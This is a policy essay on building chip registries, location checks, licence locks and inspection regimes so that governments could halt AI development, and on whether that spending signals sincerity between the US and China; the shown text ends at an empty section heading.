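# Building the Capacity to Halt AI Before Any Pause Is Agreed, and Whether It Signals Readiness to a Rival

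## The proposal and the idea of a costly signal

Halt infrastructure is the technical, legal and institutional capacity governments would need to stop the development of more capable AI systems on demand. It would include a record of who owns the processors that train AI models, ways to check where those processors are, hardware that runs only with a valid licence, and inspectors with the authority to enter data centres. A pause is a halt that governments intend to be temporary. As of December 2026, the United States and China, home to the leading AI developers, have agreed to neither. Some researchers want governments to build the capacity before any agreement exists. If one of the two countries did so, the other would have to decide whether the expense means that the builder is ready to stop.

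### MIRI's "Off Switch"

The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on technical AI safety for two decades before turning mainly to policy and communications. In May 2025 its Technical Governance Team published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an agenda of about 400 research questions. The team expects companies to build AI systems that far surpass people in every strategically important activity, without knowing how to control them, and thinks this will probably cause human extinction. It wants governments to prepare an "Off Switch", its name for halt infrastructure, and eventually use it to halt AI development worldwide until developers can show that it is safe to continue, which could take decades.

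The agenda compares this course with three others: a US government project that races to build advanced AI first, a continuation of today's light regulation, and a standoff in which states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. It rates all four on the risks of losing control of AI, misuse, war, and a harmful political order becoming permanent. The Off Switch and halt are rated "low" on the first three risks and "mid" on the last. The agenda lists as drawbacks that they are difficult to implement, delay the benefits of AI, and are not a complete strategy. These ratings are the team's judgements, and a reader who thinks loss of control is unlikely would rate the options differently.

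The main reason to build the switch before there is consensus on using it is that construction could take years, as MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the agenda points out. A "warning shot", MIRI's term for an AI disaster that falls short of catastrophe, might quickly create the political will for a short pause, but a government without the tools could do little with it. There may also be no warning shot. A short pause would allow time to set up a long moratorium, under which MIRI would still permit many uses of AI, such as narrow systems for biology and medicine.

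The authors also have a political reason. There is no consensus on a halt, but they think it should be "uncontroversial" that humanity ought to be able to stop if it decides to. People who doubt the extinction argument might still want the monitoring, which the authors expect to help against terrorism and geopolitical instability. But the capacity to halt seems more controversial than they suggest, because some government or international body would control it and others may object. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. The agenda leaves open how to get different actors to agree to build this capacity.

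Most of the plan controls AI through its chips, the specialised data-centre processors that train and run advanced models. Chips are easier to control than algorithms, which anyone can copy, because they have to be manufactured, sold and installed. Few firms can make them. Nvidia designs the largest share of the advanced ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the leading designs, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of these chips, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide. But MIRI calls the supply chain "brittle" and warns that controlling AI through chips will become much less promising if the chain expands before governments act. China is trying to expand it. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200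 chips while they tried to build their own, and that they were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

### Two claims for building early

MIRI's reasons all support one claim, that building early makes a halt faster. If two governments decided tomorrow to stop, they could begin enforcement at once if the registry, the inspectors and the legal powers already existed. Otherwise, development could continue until these were in place, and each government would have to trust the other in the meantime. An engineer and a lawyer could judge this claim by examining the devices and the statutes, without considering what a rival believes.

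Another claim about the same spending is that building early shows intent. This depends on what the rival believes. For example, Beijing sees Washington pay for the means to shut down American AI projects and concludes that Washington would really do it. The argument is the same if the roles are reversed. In signalling theory, the state that builds is the *sender*, the rival that interprets the building is the *receiver*, and what the sender privately wants is its *type*. Two types matter for a halt. A sincere state would stop if its rival stopped, and a bluffing state would let its rival stop while secretly carrying on.

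Either claim could be true without the other. A state could build a switch that works and still persuade nobody that it is ready to halt, because everyone knows it wanted the same chip registry to catch smugglers. It could also waste a fortune on a switch that does not work and still seem sincere. The argument that wins support at home can weaken the signal abroad. The more convincingly MIRI shows that the infrastructure would be worth building for its other benefits, the less a rival can infer about a state's readiness to halt from its decision to build it.

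Another difference is that MIRI describes the world coordinating to create the switch, whereas the signalling claim needs one state to move first while the other watches. MIRI does discuss one unilateral step, a domestic American pause that Washington would use as leverage for a global one, provided it was confident that other countries' technology did not yet pose a threat. But that would mean actually stopping, which is a much larger sacrifice than acquiring the ability to stop.

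### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China are discussing AI risk, but not a halt. On 20 September 2026 Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng agreed to set up a formal dialogue, with an emergency line for AI safety incidents. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, reported that Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, including AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups. Bessent added that the AI laboratories were responsible for what their agents did and could slow their research at any time. His remark leaves the decision to slow down with the companies, whereas halt infrastructure would give the state its own means of stopping AI development.

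China's commerce ministry said the September trade talks included the first AI dialogue held under the US-China economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later President Xi Jinping visited Washington, and both governments published the result. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which nearly match. Each announces a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The American text sets the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in November 2026". The American text also uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general rather than for machines of superhuman ability, where the Chinese text has "AI".

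The channel was poorly defined from the start. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

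In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the November meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plan contained no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and to keep it under human control. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human. At the end of the month, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed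 to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how this would work.

Whether that meeting was the promised exchange depends on how the September wording is read. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took it to refer to the leaders' own meeting, and on that reading the exchange took place and produced an understanding about military use. But Bessent had spoken in September of senior officials meeting in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks and the emergency line. The Reuters account of his return doesn't mention such a session or any comparison of testing methods, so it is unclear whether the session took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

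### Why a promise is not enough

Suppose that in Miami one of them did promise to pause. The other would have good reason to doubt it. A country that kept working while its rival paused would pull ahead, and without inspections it could hope to hide its work. So a bluffing state has a strong motive to promise, and it would use the same words as a sincere one.

Sincere and bluffing states would both promise to pause, so a bare promise should not change a rival's estimate of whether a state is sincere. Suppose Chinese analysts put the chance that the United States is sincere at one in five, which is odds of 1 to 4. When they observe an American action, they should multiply those odds by a ratio, the probability that a sincere state would act this way divided by the probability that a bluffing state would. For a bare promise, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. If a sincere state is three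 times as likely as a bluffing one to take some action, seeing it moves the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 per cent. If a sincere state will take an action and a bluffing state will not, seeing it shows that the state is sincere. Theorists call such an action a *separating signal*.

In the real case, the analysts would also have the American record to consult, and it gives them reasons to doubt a promise to pause. Trump has said that the main thing in the AI race is beating China, as Berkowitz recalled, and in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Bessent called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.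 Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the new curbs among the threats to the détente. This record doesn't prove that an American promise would be a bluff, but it gives a Chinese official plenty of reasons to start with a low estimate of the chance that it is sincere. American officials would be similarly suspicious of a Chinese promise.

### Four kinds of cost

A costly signal is an action that carries information because not everyone would find it worth the sacrifice. Suppose a landlord wants a tenant for a full year. Every applicant says he will stay, including one who plans to leave in three months, but one of them offers to lay a new carpet at his own expense. That may seem a fair bargain to someone who expects to stay the year, but probably not to someone who expects to leave early, so the offer gives the landlord evidence that a promise could not.

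The carpet is one kind of costly signal. Costly signals differ in whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and in whether the amount depends on what the sender does next.

The carpet is a *sunk cost*, because the tenant pays for it today and cannot recover the money whether he stays or leaves. Signing a lease with a heavy penalty for moving out early is an example of *tied hands*, because he pays nothing now and pays later only if he breaks his word. Buying furniture for the flat on a twelve-month plan that he cannot cancel creates an *installment cost*, because he must make the future payments whatever he does. A large deposit that the landlord returns at the end of the year is a *reducible cost*, because he pays it now and recovers some or all of it if he keeps his word. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished sunk costs from tied hands in 1997, and Kai Quek added the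 other two in 2021.

Each kind has a possible counterpart in a halt programme:

| | The amount is the same whatever the sender does next | The amount depends on what the sender does next |
|---|---|---|
| **The sender pays now** | Sunk cost: money spent on setting up a chip registry and training inspectors | Reducible cost: a bond lodged with a third country, which returns it if the sender halts as promised |
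| **The sender pays later** | Installment cost: upkeep of the registry and inspectors' salaries, once the state has bound itself to pay them | Tied hands: a public pledge to halt that would cost a government allies or votes if it broke it |

The September dialogue and the incident line count for little in this table. They cost either government almost nothing and don't restrict its AI projects, so a bluffing state could have agreed to them as readily as a sincere one. Halt infrastructure would be expensive, and most of the early expense would be sunk. A sunk cost distinguishes a sincere state from a bluffing one only if the bluffing state expects to gain too little to justify the expense, which is far from certain when it could gain a lead in AI.

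Upkeep is harder to classify. It looks like an installment cost, but a legislature that funds inspectors this year can refuse to next year, and a rival knows that. Unless the builder has made the funding hard to cancel, the rival can count on only the money already spent.

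## What would be built and how it would enforce a halt

Early spending on a halt would buy a registry of AI chips, a way to check where the chips are, a lock that stops a chip when its licence runs out, and inspectors. These parts depend on one another, because locks only stop the chips that have them, and inspectors need the registry to tell whether any chips are missing.

Most of the published designs come from MIRI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveyed the ways one government could check on another's AI projects. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) graded the tools for a halt by how ready they were. Later that year, MIRI published a draft treaty with a timetable in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*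 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which presented the treaty as a goal to work towards because the political will for it did not exist.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), written by a group outside MIRI, proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines technical controls inside the hardware, traceability controls that follow chips from factory to user, and regulatory controls that give officials the power to act. The group considers all three necessary. But it took most of its mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart, so the two groups' agreement is weak evidence that the designs would work.

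### The chip registry

A chip registry begins at the factory, where the manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity, ideally a cryptographic one inside the hardware, and reports it with the chip's type and buyer. Each later owner reports any sale or move, so an official can look up who holds a chip and where it should be.

MIRI's draft treaty has the most detailed version. It measures computing speed in units of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to list every cluster faster than 16 H100s, with the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips and the connections between them. It would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer, which an international technical body would have to approve. A broken chip would stay on the list until that body had certified its destruction, since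 somebody might otherwise repair and reuse it.

New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, but tracking gets harder once the chips leave the factory. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy Nvidia's chips directly from the company, others buy them from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and the rest go through distributors, which usually sell to small resellers worldwide. Sellers can forge documents or hide behind complicated company structures, so a registry that relied on paperwork alone would catch careless sellers more often than those determined to evade it.

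Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that millions existed and that they knew of no central record of them. Scher and colleagues argue that these chips matter even though new ones will soon provide most of the world's computing power, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They estimate that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, some through universities and some through South-East Asia. People who hold smuggled chips have a reason not to register them.

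Governments could look for unregistered chips by checking manufacturers' sales records, interviewing the technicians who build data centres, and monitoring electricity use. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find even a site with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search to be quite difficult.

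In late 2026 the United States has some of the records but no registry of this kind. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs American export controls, holds licence applications and export filings, which show what exporters have shipped over the years. That may differ from what is in a building today. Only some foreign data centres, which BIS has approved in advance, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to set up a central registry of exports and re-exports. This would leave out the chips in American companies' own data centres at home, which Beijing would care about most in a halt.

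### Checking where a chip is

A registry shows where a chip should be, and location verification checks whether it is there. Satellite navigation is too easy to falsify for this purpose, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that the signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre. Researchers therefore prefer to check location by timing how long a message takes to travel.

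A trusted server at a known location, called a "landmark", sends the chip a random number that the server has never used before. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored in its hardware, and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the round-trip time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km:

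200 km per ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take indirect routes and equipment along the way adds delay. To set a limit that holds for any connection, a verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which widens the circle to about 1,500 km.

Whether this is precise enough depends on how far the landmark is from the country being ruled out. A 10-millisecond response to a landmark in Seoul would leave Beijing inside the 1,000 km circle, so it could not show that a chip was outside China. A 2-millisecond response would put the chip within 200 km of Seoul and rule China out. Using several landmarks narrows the area further, because the chip has to be where all their circles overlap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the precision of such methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km.

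A fast response shows that the chip is near, but a slow one may come from either a distant chip or a nearby chip with a bad connection. An owner can therefore use the test to prove that a chip is where it should be, and officials can investigate chips that fail to respond or whose delay suddenly changes. A chip can't respond while it is in a crate or a warehouse.

The private key is the main weakness. If someone extracted it, another device could answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure enough against a capable state that possesses them.

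This helps to explain why estimates of the same technology differ so much. Avellar and Grunewald say the United States could introduce timed location checks within about a year. Scher and Thiergart allow two to four years, and Barnett and colleagues give hardware-based location tracking their lowest readiness grade. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling harder and more expensive, and a check can do that even if some people evade it. MIRI assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars to defeat the check. A system that is good enough for export control could therefore be far too weak to enforce a halt.

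Nvidia's own software belongs with the export-control uses. Nvidia announced it as an optional service that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips' temperature, power use and performance. The company also told Wccftech, a technology news site, that the software could indicate which country a chip was operating in. The software does this by timing messages to servers that Nvidia runs, according to Avellar and Grunewald, and was due to appear first on the Blackwell generation of chips. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, uses a small program on the host computer. Nvidia says this program can also check the inventory and verify that nobody has altered the firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. Converge Digest reported that Nvidia has published the program's code so that others can audit it, and that operators pay nothing for it.

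That is useful evidence that the timing method is practical. But installing the software is optional, so an owner with something to hide can leave it out, and the data goes to Nvidia. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* reported that the company insists the service has no hardware tracking and no kill switch. The Chip Security Act, a bill that a House committee approved in March 2026, would make location checks compulsory for exported chips.

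Another line of work tries to do without the key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) identifies each chip by the manufacturing differences that make it unique. Its program makes the many processing units on a chip compete to increase a shared counter, and records the order in which they succeed as the chip's answer. The order depends on both the chip and a starting number that the verifier chooses anew for each check, so an old answer cannot be reused. The manufacturer or a verifier would record each chip's answers to many starting numbers before sale and later compare new answers with that record.

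Tee and Happel tested this on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, running the program ten times on each chip with each of two starting numbers, for 480 runs in all. A single run matched the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better match from two runs was correct every time. But a test on 24 chips leaves a lot uncertain about a stock of millions. They still have to find out whether the fingerprint survives transport, ageing and changes of temperature, and whether a skilled opponent could imitate it.

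Timing is also a difficulty, because each run took about 2.9 seconds and working out a chip's location depends on milliseconds. If the running time varied by 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel about 2,900 km and back. So unless the running time was extremely steady, the method could identify a chip very well but locate it only vaguely.

### Licence locks and who holds the keys

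A government that can locate a chip still needs a way to stop it. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed giving AI chips operating licences that a regulator would have to renew. A chip without a valid licence would stop or slow down.

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a version that works without an internet connection. The authority licenses a chip to perform a fixed number of calculations, and the chip counts them. When the allowance runs out, the owner must obtain a new licence, which can arrive over a network or on a physical device. Intel set a commercial precedent for this by selling some of its Xeon processors with features that customers can pay to activate later.

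The size of the allowance determines how quickly a halt takes effect. An H100 at its nominal speed performs about 6 × 10²⁰ calculations in a week. If that were the allowance and the authority stopped issuing licences, every chip working at full speed would stop within a week. A chip that had been idle would still have its allowance, so licences would also need an expiry date. Shorter licences would halt chips sooner, but a fault at the licensing office would also interrupt ordinary work sooner.

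Al Ramiah and colleagues think manufacturers could add a basic lock to existing chips within a year through a firmware update, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could also decline the update. A stronger design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a small secure processor beside the AI chip and encloses both in a tamper-proof box, which could destroy the chip if somebody tried to break in. The secure processor could enforce licences and monitor what the chip was doing.

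That would make a more selective halt possible. A simple lock stops everything, including hospital software and translation services that run on finished models. MIRI's draft treaty would ban only large training runs, which create or improve models, and would let people keep using existing ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest an interim method that needs no new chips, which is to divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips with only slow connections between them. Running a text model sends little data between groups, while training one normally sends a great deal. This gap is narrowing, however. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 2025 Google DeepMind work that cut the connection speed needed for large-scale training by a factor of about a hundred.

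Tamper-proof locks are still years away. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2024 that hardware able to withstand a state's secret attempts to cheat would take two to five years to develop, although less secure versions might be workable within months. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and thought two to five more years was still the best estimate. They were more hopeful about adding the hardware to existing chips, which they thought could take one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips.

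Even if the lock worked perfectly, its effect would depend on who issued the licences. If a US agency alone issued them, it could stop American laboratories within days, but it could also let them restart without asking anyone, so the lock would give Beijing little protection against a reversal of US policy. The agency could also shut down any licensed chips that China had bought, which would give Chinese companies a strong reason not to buy them.

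Scher and colleagues discuss two ways to share the control. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or every new chip could require approval from several governments to keep running, so that any one of them could stop everybody's chips by withholding its approval. The draft treaty requires neither, though it includes remote deactivation among the methods that its governing council, initially the United States and China, might use. The council needs consensus for its active decisions, so each country could apparently block an order to switch off its own chips. This is much weaker protection against a partner that has started to cheat than shared approval would be, because stopping that partner's chips would require its consent.

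Both countries would also have to trust the lock. A manufacturer, or a government with influence over one, could add a hidden way to open it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a study of how to make hardware trustworthy, concludes that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends several layers of checks by neutral bodies.

American locks would reach only American-designed chips, so a lock in every Nvidia processor would not affect one from Huawei. China already produces some notable AI chips, and Chinese buyers are ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, so the share of Chinese computing power that an American lock could stop may shrink. Beijing could require locks on Chinese chips, but then Washington would have to trust hardware that Chinese firms had designed. The registry would have the same problem, because it would depend on reports from Chinese factories. Until each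 country had locks that the other trusted, confirming a halt in China would depend mostly on in-person inspections.

### Inspectors

Inspection needs the least new technology. Barnett and colleagues give periodic visits and continuous monitoring of data centres their highest grade for readiness, meaning that there is no technical obstacle. But a government still has to hire and train inspectors and give them the legal right to enter.

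Avellar and Grunewald describe a typical visit. The operator first supplies a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks and its delivery records. At the site, the inspectors check a random sample of chips against the list, photograph what they find and report any discrepancies. They don't have to check every chip. If an operator has removed 5 per cent of the chips from a large site, inspectors who look for 60 chips at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If the operator has removed only 1 per cent, they need to look for about 300 for the same chance.

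Serial numbers are only labels, however. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged smuggling scheme in which non-working replicas stood in for servers that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether the equipment works and look for signs of tampering. A stronger check is to switch a chip on and verify its identity cryptographically.

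Sampling also can't find a chip that was never on the list. In Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated its early inspections on declared facilities and failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities. Inspectors of AI chips would similarly need intelligence, whistleblowers and the right to visit undeclared sites.

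Inspectors would also need to arrive quickly. The draft treaty suggests that they should be able to reach any monitored cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Avellar and Grunewald offer a cheaper way to get some of the benefit of surprise. An official picks serial numbers at random from the registry and gives the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A chip smuggled abroad would probably not arrive in time. Operators already replace faulty chips routinely, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in one study of 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips, so a few extra removals should cause little disruption.

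Inspectors based in embassies are better suited to enforcing export controls than a halt between rivals. American inspectors have no general right to enter a Chinese data centre, and Chinese inspectors have none in the United States. A treaty would have to create these rights, and each country would then have to require private companies to honour them. The United States did this in 1998, when Congress passed a law to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American firms. The US nuclear regulator also already stations two permanent inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

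The United States would currently struggle to supply enough people. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS had difficulty carrying out its existing export checks in July 2026 because its budget was small and its technology outdated. They would like private auditors to share the work, but no system exists for accrediting them. Monitoring every large data centre in two countries would be a bigger job than checking exports.

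### A halt with the capacity in place

Suppose Washington and Beijing decide to halt after years of preparation. They already know about every cluster with more computing power than 1,000 H100s, have cameras in the largest data centres and have trained their inspectors.

Each government orders companies to end prohibited training and forbids anyone to move chips. The licensing authorities stop renewing licences for chips that must shut down. Inspectors from both countries go to the largest sites, compare the chips with the registry and check power use. Where inspectors can't verify that chips are doing only permitted work, the draft treaty requires the operator to switch them off, and inspectors or other approved methods must continually confirm that the chips stay off.

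At this point the location check stops working, because a chip without power can't answer a timed signal. Somebody could move it without changing any reading. The two governments would have to rely on cameras, tamper-evident seals and repeated counts to keep track of the chips they had shut down. If the halt left chips running on permitted work, they would be easier to track remotely, but the halt would be harder to verify in other ways.

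Smaller clusters come later. MIRI's timetable roughly matches the time a cluster of each size would need to exceed the draft treaty's limit for a training run, 10²⁴ calculations:

| Computing power of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach the training limit | Deadline to bring it under monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | About 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | About 12 days | Day 10 |
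| 100 | About 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | About 2 years | Year 2 |

This order lets governments cover most of the computing power quickly, because a few large sites hold most of the chips. But the times apply only if each cluster works alone. Ten clusters of 1,000 chips could finish almost as fast as one of 10,000 if their owners connected them well enough, and the deadline for monitoring them would then be more than a week too late.

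The limit is also low. MIRI set it in 2025 slightly below the computing power used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier at the time. A training run a hundred times larger than the limit would take the 100,000-chip cluster about 12 days. An inspector who arrived on the third day would be too late to prevent a run at the limit but could still interrupt the larger one.

Each government might be confident within a day or two that the other's largest sites had shut down, and after some months that the medium-sized ones had. Confidence that the other had no secret project would depend on intelligence work for as long as the halt lasted, so neither could declare the whole shutdown confirmed on a particular day.

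A halt may now need to cover running existing models as well as training new ones. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. AI systems have since taken on a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. If a halt let companies run their best existing models freely, much of that research could continue. Checking what a model is working on is also harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

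### The same halt without it

If the two governments decided on a halt with none of this in place, they could still do a lot in the first few days. Many of the largest data centres are public knowledge, and Scher and colleagues think authorities could locate the other large ones within days or weeks. A government with the necessary emergency powers could order the operators to switch them off. Satellites can detect the heat from these sites, so the other government would have some evidence that the operators had obeyed.

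If a pause were agreed before this capacity existed, officials would have to write reporting rules and search several years of sales records before they knew how many chips were missing. They would have to recruit inspectors while still negotiating where the inspectors could go. If a data center operator went to court, the government might discover that it had no legal power to enter or close the site. The chips would have no hardware locks, and engineers would need years to develop good ones.

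During that time each government would know that its rival might be using the confusion to hide chips. A cluster of 10,000 H100s hidden for two weeks could complete about eleven training runs at the treaty limit, or make a good start on a much larger one. MIRI is therefore right that preparation would make a halt faster, but the time saved would depend on the size of the site. It may be days or weeks for the largest sites, because an order to switch off would work without a registry, and it is probably months for medium-sized clusters. Preparation helps a government most with confirming that its rival has halted, which it needs to do before it can safely keep its own data centres closed.

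### What takes longest to build

Scher and Thiergart list six things that governments need to start early. Physical inspections are not on the list because they could begin as soon as the two sides agreed to allow them. Two of the six are new hardware. FlexHEGs would take one to three years if engineers fitted them beside existing chips. Building the stronger security into new chips would take two to five years, including the time needed to replace most of the old chips. Chips that can run models but are useless for training would take at least two years to develop, before mass production could begin. Scher and Thiergart warn that such chips may be impossible, because researchers could find new ways to train on them.

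The list also includes a data centre that both countries trust. Its staff could repeat a sample of an operator's declared calculations and confirm that they matched, without revealing the operator's secrets to the other country. Building it might require years of joint work, because either country might suspect the other of tampering with the equipment. MIRI also wants laboratories to protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. Inspectors can monitor how people use a model if its weights stay in a few buildings, but monitoring may be impossible once copies spread. Protecting weights from theft by the most capable states could take many years.

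The remaining two items are to track and concentrate existing chips, and to do the same for the supply chain that makes new ones. Neither requires new technology, but delay makes both harder, because chips transferred without a record have to be found later and each new factory is another site to monitor.

Part of the preparation is to avoid building certain facilities. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres inside sensitive military sites, where foreign inspectors would be least welcome, and Scher and colleagues ask governments not to build secret data centres.

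## What the infrastructure costs and who pays

Location verification is the only part of halt infrastructure that researchers have priced in any detail. Their estimates range from under $1 million over several years to about $12.5 million a year. Almost all of this work is about export control, so the estimates are for a system to catch smugglers, and a halt would need a stronger one.

### Location checks

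In 2024 IAPS estimated that a timed-signal system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. In a footnote, it guessed that each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, figures it called "extremely tentative". It expected to need several dozen servers at most. At those rates, forty servers would cost $300,000 to $900,000 over three years.

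At the upper end of the price range, the servers alone would use up most of the million. IAPS thought the chips would probably need only a firmware update, which might be cheap. But little would be left to pay engineers or the officials who would investigate chips that failed the check.

IAPS budgeted for so few servers because it considered only the easy task of showing that a chip is not in a restricted country. A few landmarks would cover all of North America because it is so far from China, while East Asia would need roughly one for each big city or subregion. A halt would require governments to confirm that each chip was at its registered site, which would take many more landmarks close to the data centres.

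A later IAPS estimate was much higher, with more servers and a higher price for each. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported it as 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Transformer added that a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips had used servers in Google's cloud, so a government might save money by renting.

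The fullest study is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. *Tracking AI Chips* tested each method of finding a chip against four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The methods were physical inspections, video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and geolocation by timed signals met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. This result counts against the mail-in inspections that Avellar and Grunewald favour, in which owners would have to send randomly chosen chips to an embassy.

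CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two remaining methods, inspections and timed signals, modelling what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any scenario. CSET therefore recommends a central timed-signal system, with inspectors to follow up its leads.

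The ten million scenarios all vary the inputs to one model, so they can't show whether the model is right. They also concern smuggling rather than a halt. Inspections would be much more useful in a halt, because many chips would be switched off and unable to respond to a signal.

CSET concludes that location verification would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost", generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that its serious shortcomings have had too little attention. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical commentary from a free-market think tank, gives CSET's range for the network as 39 to 500 landmark servers. At IAPS's later price of $25,000 each, the network would cost about $1 million to $12.5 million a year.

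Few people would call $12.5 million a non-trivial cost for the US government, so CSET was probably not referring mainly to the servers when it used that term. It wants a single body to know where every chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner, a certified third party to run the servers, and inspectors to investigate the leads. The 2024 estimate covers hardly any of this. IAPS costed a small network of servers, while CSET assessed a whole enforcement system, so the two organisations disagree less about prices than it appears from the headline figures.

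How the chip signs its answers also affects the price. According to R Street, CSET found that signing in software would be cheapest and least secure. Signing in hardware would be most secure but would not cover chips already in use, so CSET recommended firmware as a compromise. A halt between rival states might need the hardware version.

Industry would bear much of the early cost. CSET suggests that BIS should at first let each company choose its own method and impose one only after a test period. Nvidia already pays for Fleet Intelligence, its free location tool. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool.

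Nvidia's location-verification tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The tool's signed answers work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips. Nvidia gave no start date for requiring the tool and did not say what would happen to companies that refused. The requirement does not apply to American companies.

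### Registry, locks and inspectors

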